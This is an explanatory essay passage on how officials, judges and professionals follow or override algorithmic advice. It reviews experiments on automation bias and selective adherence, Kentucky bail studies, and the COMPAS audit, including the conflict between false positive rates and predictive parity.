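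But the researchers had also switched from the general public to civil servants, so the scandal may not be the whole explanation. Among civil servants who were unfamiliar with government algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the expert, not a significant difference. The distrust was therefore concentrated among those who knew about such algorithms, whether from the news or from their own work, and it could fade if it came from the news.

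### Newer experiments with caseworkers and cadets

Two recent experiments tested people whose work is close to public administration. They give different impressions of how easily people accept wrong advice.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. These caseworkers do not decide claims, but they need to know the same rules as the officials who do. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They wrote the suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy between caseworkers, from 53% to 100%.

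Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the weakest chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored 57%, and those with the best, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers without a chatbot did well on these questions, so ignorance cannot explain the drop. The wrong suggestions seem to have drawn people away from answers they could have found themselves.

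The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers without a chatbot scored 22%. Those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, though copying its answers would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall an "AI underreliance plateau", and suggest that people may have lacked trust or been unable to judge the suggestions' quality. This mixture looks like the behaviour of people who could not reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones. A general belief that machines are objective would not produce it.

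This experiment was in some ways the reverse of the Dutch ones. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to look anything up, so they saw no contrary evidence and had only their memories to rely on. At work they could have checked the policy manual, although busy caseworkers might not have. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, and a wrong hint from a supervisor might have misled the caseworkers just as badly.

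Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a hypothetical target. After giving a first answer, each cadet received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. This design usefully records what people thought before they received advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public from nine countries who did the same task in an earlier study.

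Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, which includes the use of AI, may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. Cadets may also have taken a military task more seriously than the public did. The result may not apply to civilian officials, because the cadets are future army officers and identifying a target has little in common with reading a benefit claim.

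Experiments may disagree partly because the task matters more to some participants than to others. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks from their own field. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result, while those that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. Experiments with online workers, such as Beck and colleagues', may therefore overstate how much officials defer. But a caseworker with thirty files to close by evening also has a reason to hurry, and may behave more like an online worker than like an expert who has set aside an hour for a study.

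Research in real offices also finds little blind deference. In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline public employees about the algorithmic tools they used. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, a smaller number ignored it and few deferred to it. These findings rely on the employees' own accounts, though, and people who defer too much may still describe themselves as careful.

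Transcripts avoid some of this problem because they record what people said while deciding. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim records of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This may be sensible, since a mid-range score gives little reason to change a decision. But it also means that the tool has most influence when its output looks most certain, so errors in extreme scores are the most likely to affect a decision.

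Most of this evidence covers people's first hour or less with a tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference may grow as officials get used to algorithms and come to trust them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that supports this concern. In that review, people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An official who checks 20 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong once in 200 would find, on average, one mistake every ten working days, and might naturally start checking less closely.

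Many public systems are wrong much more often than that. Council staff who reviewed housing benefit claims found no error in nearly two-thirds of the claims the tool flagged, so they regularly saw that it could be wrong. Staff who rarely learn how cases turned out don't get this regular evidence of mistakes, and their trust in a system can grow whether or not it is accurate.

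## How officials' own preferences shape which advice they follow

An official can pass on a system's bias without trusting the system much. Suppose fraud software flags young men too often, and the official who reviews the flags also suspects young men. The official opens every file, finds the flags on young men convincing and dismisses many of those on older women. The software's mistakes get through because they match what the official already expected. Participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study showed this kind of selective adherence when judging teachers with Moroccan-Dutch names.

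Overrides can also add a bias that the software does not have. In the invented figures below, groups A and B each contain 1,000 equally honest claimants, and officials clear 40 flags in every row.

| Situation | Flags on A / B | Flags officials clear, A / B | Flags that stand, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair software, overrides favour B | 100 / 100 | 10 / 30 | 90 / 70 |
| Software biased against A, overrides correct it | 130 / 100 | 35 / 5 | 95 / 95 |
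| Software biased against A, overrides favour B | 130 / 100 | 10 / 30 | 120 / 70 |

An agency that counted only the total number of overrides could not tell these three offices apart.

### An experiment on hiring and lending

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human review prevents discrimination by AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to simulate work. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much of it to pay back, which simulated borrowing.

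The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 worked without AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Those with AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant, so professionals with the generic model could see men gain marks for their gender and women lose them. The researchers also told the generic-model group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair-model group that relying on theirs would ensure they did not.

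The professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones, but they did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Professionals without AI favoured women over otherwise similar men. This gap disappeared among professionals who used the fair AI models and reversed among those who used the generic ones. Those who used the generic models also discriminated against Italians, but this result is less striking because professionals without AI already tended to favour Germans.

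A small influence can have this effect if it consistently favors the same group. In an invented example, reviewers without AI choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman. They then get a system that recommends the man in 800 of the pairs. If they follow it in one pair out of ten and otherwise choose as before, they will pick about 488 women, so their slight preference for women becomes a slight preference for men.

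Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the system, and as a group they earned no more than professionals without AI. However, the researchers trained the models on data from the same applicants, with no separate test set, so the advice was probably better than it would have been for new applicants. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so "algorithm aversion" may be the wrong label.

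The professionals' choices also reflected their own preferences about applicants, which Gaudeul and colleagues had asked about beforehand. About 60% preferred Germans and 51% preferred men, and people in both countries tended to prefer their compatriots. These preferences predicted choices about equally strongly with a fair model, a generic model or no AI. The researchers had wondered whether people might use even fair advice to discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this, but fair advice did not reduce the influence of people's preferences either.

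### Why the warning made no difference

The researchers had told these professionals which characteristics caused the problem, and the screen showed how each one affected an applicant's grade. Officials rarely know this about the software they use. Someone who wanted to disregard gender could have ignored that line of the table. If a lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, this group should have followed the generic models less than the other group followed the fair ones.

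One possible reason is that both groups followed the advice so little that a warning could not reduce their reliance on it much further. Another is that participants were paid for picking high performers and lost no money by discriminating. HR professionals earned more when the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned whatever their borrower paid back. A participant who thought the generic model was good at picking high performers therefore had a financial reason to use it despite the warning.

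The researchers later held interviews and small workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, and these suggest a third reason. The volunteers understood the problem quite well, since they distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's. But they saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system, and said they got too little feedback to judge whether their decisions or the system's had been right.

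The European Commission wanted to know whether people who discriminate when using AI do so on purpose or because they trust it too much or too little. It reasoned that deliberate discrimination might call for strict controls, while well-meaning people might only need help. The volunteers could recognise a bias and still leave it to their employer to decide whether it mattered, so they did not fit either description well. Training in how models work would not change that, though a clear instruction from the employer might.

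Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the policy report on the experiment, writing that overseers "often conform to AI biases" that suit their organisation's norms. The evidence for "often" is thin, because it comes from thirteen volunteers. They have stronger evidence for their argument that policymakers cannot assume human oversight will remove an AI system's bias, because the choices of several hundred professionals showed that it did not.

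It is less clear how far the result applies to government. The participants worked in private companies and did a simplified task with a few euros at stake. A benefits official doesn't earn a bonus for picking profitable claimants and has to treat people equally. But a public agency can have aims that play a similar role, such as reducing overpayments. An official who knows that a fraud model flags foreign nationals more often might accept this for the same reason the participants gave.

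### Police officers and advice that fits their experience

Officials may also prefer advice that fits their professional experience, which is a better reason than favouring their compatriots. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), tested this with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, they chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

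The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place would seem right to them. In the robbery scenario, for example, officers expected the suspects to leave by the motorway in a fast car. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the place officers would expect and whether it included a one-sentence explanation. The officers then rated how much they trusted the recommendation, from 1 to 7.

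| Average trust (1 to 7) | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation went against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation fitted professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.4 points more when it fitted their judgement, after statistical adjustment. Explanations made no significant difference, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following the recommendation, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

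Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. The size of the effect calls for some caution, because officers did not dismiss advice that went against their judgement. Such advice still scored above the midpoint of the scale.

An unbiased officer would also have good reason to put more trust in advice that matches their own judgment. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the right one of two places 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, the system is right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). When they disagree, it is right only half the time. The study's scenarios had no correct answers, so its results cannot distinguish prejudice from this kind of sound reasoning.

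The calculation depends on the official's mistakes being unrelated to the system's, and in government they often are not. A predictive system trained on records of where police made arrests may have the same biases as the officers who use it. If both overestimate crime in one neighbourhood, an officer will take the system's recommendation of that neighbourhood as a second opinion, though it largely repeats the officers' own judgement. The officer will trust the system most where both make the same mistake.

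Selten and colleagues argue that officers who rely on their own judgement can stop bad advice but will not catch mistakes that match their own biases. Officers may also reject advice from a system that has been carefully corrected for bias, because advice meant to correct their habits will seem wrong to them.

### Unequal use of the same risk score

Unlike these two experiments, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured whether people give the same score more weight for some groups than for others. Green and Chen recruited 554 Americans through a website that pays for small tasks. Participants read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. They could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. About 300 saw a risk score with each profile, while the other 250 or so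 did not. The software that produced the score did not use race, but every profile stated the defendant's race.

Because both groups assessed the same 500 defendants, Green and Chen could calculate how far the score had moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it).

The score's average influence was 0.61, where 0 means people ignored the score and 1 means they adopted it fully. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, it had almost the same influence for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. For example, people who would have estimated a risk of 30% on their own but saw a score of 40% would on average raise their estimate to 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

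That difference is small for any one defendant. Green and Chen found a larger difference in how participants departed from the score. Participants gave a higher estimate than the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and a lower estimate for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants. They matched the score for 41% of defendants in both groups, so comparing override rates would have shown no difference between the groups.

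Much of this second difference came from defendants' records rather than directly from race. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. The software had already counted these records, so participants were counting them twice, like the official who was suspicious of a claimant's house moves. This is partly a problem of skill, and an agency could address it by telling officials what the score covers. Double counting would not explain the difference in influence, because race still mattered there after Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' records.

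The score nevertheless made people more accurate. If an estimate of 50% or more counts as a prediction of trouble, participants wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of harmless defendants without the score and 14.8% with it. The software alone did so for 10.1%. The score narrowed the gap between participants and the software by a similar share for both races, so an agency that removed it to prevent unequal use would also lose this gain in accuracy.

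Participants could not tell how accurate or fair the software had been on the defendants they saw, and those who were more confident in their own estimates did worse. Green and Chen stress that these were lay people who spent about 20 minutes on the task. Judges know more about defendants and may rely less on a score. They also see a defendant's name and face, so race could influence them more than it did participants, who saw it only as a single word in a profile.

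### Judges in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky began to require judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in 2018. According to Green and Chen's summary of her study, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released on those terms rose only to about 35% before declining.

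The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the magazine. On a broader measure that includes people who paid for their release, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but the actual increase was 4 points.

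These judges overrode the machine rather than deferring to it, and they did so in favour of the kind of decisions they had made before. The reason might be prejudice, caution or knowledge of the cases, but we can't tell which from the totals.

The economist Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions by race from 2011 to 2013, when the state changed the recommendations that came with defendants' scores but not the scores themselves. Defendants with low or moderate scores began to receive a lenient recommendation, while those with high scores did not. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the scale ran from 0 to 24, and scores of 14 or more counted as high. Albright could therefore compare defendants on either side of that cutoff, before and after the change.

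Albright found that the new recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50%, but that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The overrides therefore reduced the benefit more for Black defendants.

This is compatible with Stevenson's study, which found that the risk assessments had no effect on racial disparities. If judges detained Black defendants more often before the change and then overrode lenient recommendations more often for them, the old gap could have continued even though the tool gave the same advice for the same score.

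Unequal overrides do not prove that individual judges treated people unequally. If judges in counties with more Black defendants were stricter with everyone, the statewide figures would show a racial gap even though no judge had considered race. The judges may also have known things that the score left out, such as a threat to a witness. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing demands on them. A judge who cites a score only when it supports the decision may be responding to these institutional pressures rather than to the defendant's race.

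### Overrides that add information

Some overrides rest on facts that the software lacks, as when the Allegheny screener knew that a child's father was in jail. In some child-welfare offices, workers' overrides have reduced racial disparities. The two laboratory experiments on unequal treatment gave participants almost no chance to make this kind of correction. The HR and banking professionals saw the same characteristics that the generic models used, and Green and Chen's participants saw only what the software had used, plus the defendant's race and gender. When participants overrode a recommendation, they could only weigh the same facts differently or consider the characteristics that the fair software had left out.

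These experiments therefore test human review under unfavourable conditions. An official who can phone a claimant's landlord or ask about a gap in employment can contribute more to the decision. But contact with a claimant also reveals their accent, manner and style of dress, and more information gives an official's preferences more ways to influence the decision.

The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they were better than an AI system at judging an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. The first kind of judgment is easier to check. If an official clears a flag because a bank record is out of date, a colleague can check the record. But if an official upholds a flag because the claimant seemed evasive, the colleague has only the official's impression to rely on, and the official may not know whether the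 claimant's nationality influenced it.

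## The COMPAS audit and why bias is hard to see in single cases

An official who has no prejudices and plenty of time can still pass on a biased score, because the bias may not be visible in any one case. The best-known example comes from Broward County, Florida. In 2008, its sheriff's office decided to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and the office has since used it to score nearly everyone soon after arrest. Judges get the scores when they decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016, Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of the American newsroom ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the tool made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. Some later works, such as *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), date the article to 2022, probably because *Ethics of Data and Analytics* (Martin,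 2022) reprinted it.

### What ProPublica compared

The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. According to the accompanying method note, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched public court records up to 1 April 2016 for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. They took each person's race from the sheriff's records.

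COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's user guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, a period also taken from Northpointe's guide. It excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

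ProPublica had enough follow-up for 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate (non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
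| False negative rate (reoffenders with a low score) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher-risk score, nearly twice the rate among white defendants. The opposite error was more common among white defendants, and almost half of those who reoffended had low scores.

Differences in criminal records explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that, among defendants in the same data who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

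None of the 137 questions in COMPAS is about race. They include whether a parent went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told ProPublica that a score becomes less accurate if it leaves out everything that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness.

### What the audit says about judges

ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. It did not measure whether judges or jail staff noticed the disparity or how often they followed a score, and it relied on interviews and court cases for evidence about them. The audit is therefore strong evidence about the software but weak evidence about the people using it.

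The most detailed case is Paul Zilly's. He was convicted of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools in Barron County, Wisconsin. At his sentencing on 15 February 2013, the prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. But Judge James Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for general reoffending. Babler said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

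Zilly appealed, and a public defender called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and did not like the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone. In November 2013 Babler reduced the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

By the judge's own account, the score added six months to the sentence. Such direct evidence that a score changed a decision is rare. But Babler was estimating in hindsight, after the tool's inventor had warned against relying on it, and even without the score he would apparently have exceeded the year the prosecutor recommended. The case concerns how much weight one man's score deserved, which may have been very little, and has little to do with noticing a racial disparity. In Broward County, only 20% of the people whom COMPAS rated a medium or high risk for violence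 were charged with a violent crime in the next two years. Wisconsin had not finished checking how well the tool worked in that state.

Other judges may have paid less attention to the scores. John Hurley, who oversaw most of Broward's pretrial release hearings, said the scores had helped him when he was new but that he had not relied on COMPAS "in a couple years". Hurley had set bond for Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old with a score of 8, and her friend Sade Jones, who had a medium score. They had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter in the street and dropped them when a woman ran after them. The recommended bond was $0, but Hurley raised it to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. He later could not remember the case or say whether the scores had influenced him.

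ProPublica found that people in Broward with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial. It noted that this doesn't prove judges were following the scores, since people with higher scores may also be poorer and less able to pay bond.

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues used more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS to examine whether it affected sentences. After the change, judges were much less likely to lock up people with low scores than similar people had been before, and much more likely to lock up people with high scores. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants tended to have higher scores.

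A county official had told ProPublica that Broward does not use risk scores in sentencing. If he was right, the scores may have affected sentences indirectly, for example because a defendant who has already spent weeks in jail has a weaker bargaining position. Something else may also have changed in Broward around the same time, which a before-and-after comparison can't easily rule out. If the result is sound, though, each judge would have seen fewer people from both groups going to jail, and could have taken that as a sign that the tool was working well for everyone.

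### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis and instead compared the proportion of people labeled high-risk who reoffended in each racial group. The proportions were similar, as they are in ProPublica's own table (63% and 59%). Chouldechova calls this property predictive parity. She also found that people with the same score, such as a 7, reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups, a property known as calibration.

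ProPublica and Northpointe measured different things, so "both were right," according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk, while Northpointe measured how often that label was correct.

Even specialists can blur this distinction. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says ProPublica found that more Black than white defendants "labeled *high risk*" committed no crime after release. That is true of the raw numbers (805 against 349), but the share of people with the label who committed no crime was slightly lower for Black defendants (37%) than for white defendants (41%). An official who read the textbook's sentence as a claim about shares would conclude that a high score is less reliable for a Black defendant, which is not what ProPublica found.

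### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with predictive parity must make unequal errors. Her formula is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders the tool labels low risk). PPV is the positive predictive value (the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend).

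The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for instance, 40 labels are wrong for every 60 that are right. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of non-reoffenders the tool labels high risk. Dividing that by the total number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

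The table below applies this to two invented groups of 1,000 people. In both groups the tool labels 60% of reoffenders high-risk (an FNR of 0.4), and 60% of its high-risk labels are right (a PPV of 0.6).

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
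| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its high-risk labels are correct equally often. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label. The first group has more reoffenders, so it gets more high-risk labels and therefore more wrong ones, and these are spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

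In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A developer could still equalise the false positive rates, but would have to either miss more Black reoffenders or let the labels be less reliable for one group than the other. Chouldechova calculated that bringing the rate for Black defendants down to the white level, while keeping the labels equally reliable, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be preferable in some cases to let reliability differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group, and found that even a small difference would allow a developer to bring the error rates much closer together.

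Other researchers put more weight on the drawbacks of fairness rules. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward data to compare rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. The rules that met common definitions of fairness detained some low-risk defendants and were worse for public safety. A county has to decide whether to accept that tradeoff. A judge or clerk looking at a single file can't settle it, however well they understand the formula.

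### Problems with the data

The formula takes the recorded base rates as given, but there are reasons to doubt them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica selected people. To allow two years of follow-up, ProPublica should have dropped everyone scored after 1 April 2014, but it dropped only those who had not reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. Without them, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

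The mistake barely affects ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, so removing reoffenders cannot change it, and Barenstein found that the false negative rate hardly moved either. The mistake has a larger effect on how reliable the labels appear. If the overall error rates stay the same and the reoffending rate falls to 36.2%, a higher-risk label is right about 52% of the time rather than 61%. The mistake would therefore have misled an official deciding how far to trust a high score more than a reader checking whether the errors were unequal.

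Critics also argued that ProPublica should not have counted medium scores as "higher risk." But the disparity remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

Both sides also used arrests as a proxy for crime, which is a more basic problem. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people in the data who "did not reoffend" probably did. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones. Some white defendants whose low scores look correct would then be reoffenders whom police never caught. Northpointe's evidence that a score means the same for both races would also be in doubt, and more arrest data could not resolve the question.

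### Which biases an official could correct

If a Broward judge had read *Machine Bias* and then seen a Black defendant with a score of 8, it's not obvious what the judge should have done differently. A score of 8 meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants, and ProPublica found that Black defendants reoffended at somewhat higher rates in every risk category. Lowering the score because of the defendant's race would have made the prediction less accurate, at least as measured by arrests. The judge could reasonably have decided to give all scores less weight, or that a score alone should not keep anyone in jail. But the audit did not identify which Black defendants with high scores were harmless.

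The same audit also found a bias between women and men. Of the women COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who knew that a high score indicated a lower risk for a woman than for a man could have adjusted for it in each case. ProPublica warned that officials might overlook the difference. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it.

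Whether knowing about a bias helps an official correct it in a single case therefore depends on the kind of bias. Officials can learn to give a score less weight when it is less reliable for one group, as the UK's fraud model was for claimants aged 55 to 65. But if the score is equally reliable across groups and one group gets many more high scores, officials have nothing to correct in a single case. Training could still teach them that the disparity exists and perhaps prompt them to report it.

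### How many cases one official would need

To notice the disparity over time, a judge would have to exclude the defendants who reoffended, divide the rest by race and count how many in each group had received a higher-risk score.

With only a few cases, chance can easily hide a disparity. Suppose a judge has followed ten Black and ten white defendants who did not reoffend. At the Broward rates of about 45% and 23%, the judge should expect four or five higher-risk scores among the Black defendants and two or three among the white defendants. But about one time in five, the white defendants would have at least as many higher-risk scores as the Black defendants.

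Statisticians commonly plan a study to have a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. By that standard, the judge would need about 70 non-reoffenders from each group to detect a gap of 45% against 23%, but about 680 from each to detect a gap of 15% against 10%. Even with the smaller gap, the tool would wrongly label non-reoffenders in one group 1.5 times as often as in the other.

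The judge would also have to follow people who go on to reoffend, since nobody knows in advance who they are. At the Broward base rates, the judge would have to follow about 260 defendants to find 70 non-reoffenders in each group, and about 2,500 to find 680. A judge who decided ten such cases a week would reach 260 in six months and 2,500 in nearly five years.

A busy judge or a caseworker who reviews fraud flags every day sees enough cases to detect a gap as large as the one in Broward. But to find it, the judge would have to record each defendant's race and score, wait two years, and then look up every name in the court records. This work is mostly clerical, and few officials have the time or a reason to do it.

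### Outcomes that detention hides

Waiting does not help with defendants the judge keeps in jail, because they have little opportunity to show that they would have stayed out of trouble. In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants with high scores, of whom 60 would be arrested again if released. The judge detains 80 and releases 20. If those 20 are typical of the whole group, police arrest 12 of them again. The judge hears about those 12 and may conclude that the scores are sound and that releasing people is dangerous. Of the 80 in jail, 32 would not have been arrested again, but no record will show which ones.

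A judge learns about only one kind of mistake. If police arrest someone the judge released, a victim or a newspaper may complain, but if the judge detains someone unnecessarily, nothing happens that could reveal the mistake. Judges are therefore least likely to discover false positives from experience, and these were the more damaging half of ProPublica's finding for Black defendants.

A benefits office has a milder version of the problem because wrongly refused claimants can appeal, and a successful appeal exposes the mistake. But some people give up, and the office may then count those refusals as fraud prevented.

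ProPublica partly avoided this problem because most defendants eventually leave jail, and it could follow them afterwards. But their behavior after jail doesn't show what they would have done if the judge had released them immediately, because time in jail may change how someone behaves, for example if they lose their job.

Economists have developed ways to estimate the missing outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used them to study judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Judges would find it very hard to know which group they belonged to, because some of the evidence they would need is missing, and experience alone might make both groups equally confident.

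The same kind of method can test software. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull examined algorithmic bail recommendations and estimated that 77% of the racial disparity in them was unwarranted, meaning it did not reflect differences in how likely people were to reoffend or miss court. They found a similar level of discrimination in a simpler model inspired by a widely used risk tool. The researchers built these models themselves, so the 77% does not describe any tool a court was using. It does suggest that unequal base rates need not explain all of a disparity, even though Chouldechova's formula shows that they can produce one.

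### Who could have found the disparity earlier

ProPublica's central calculation was a table of counts, and others had the data to make one years earlier. According to ProPublica, researchers at Florida State University evaluated COMPAS in Broward in 2010 and concluded that its accuracy was "equivalent" for defendants of different races. They did not check whether the tool wrongly labelled one group high risk more often. Northpointe's own 2009 study compared accuracy for Black and white men (67% and 69%) but did not include that check either. In 2012, New York State published an evaluation covering more than 16,000 people on probation, but it did not examine race. A spokeswoman said the study was meant only to test whether the tool fitted the state's probation population.

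These evaluators had the technical skill, but they asked how accurate the tool was, and a tool can be similarly accurate for two groups even when its errors harm one and favour the other. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army had already compared a different risk score's errors by race. Among 532 men in a work-release programme, he found that the tool had wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. ProPublica modelled its table on his. If a charity's researcher could make this comparison with 532 people, a county that scored thousands a year could have made it too.

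The UK benefits department DWP, by contrast, examined its own software in the fairness assessment it published in July 2025. It found a pattern similar to the one in Broward. The model referred non-UK nationals for fraud review far more often than UK nationals, though its flags were about as reliable for both groups.

The two audits used different data. The Broward sheriff had recorded everyone's race, so ProPublica could compare racial groups, while DWP lacked the data to do so. ProPublica also took its outcomes from court records. The judges who saw the scores had not written those records, though the police had influenced them by choosing whom to arrest. DWP relied on its own officials' refusals. If those officials were harsher on foreign claimants, their refusals would make the model look as reliable for foreign claimants as for others when it was not.

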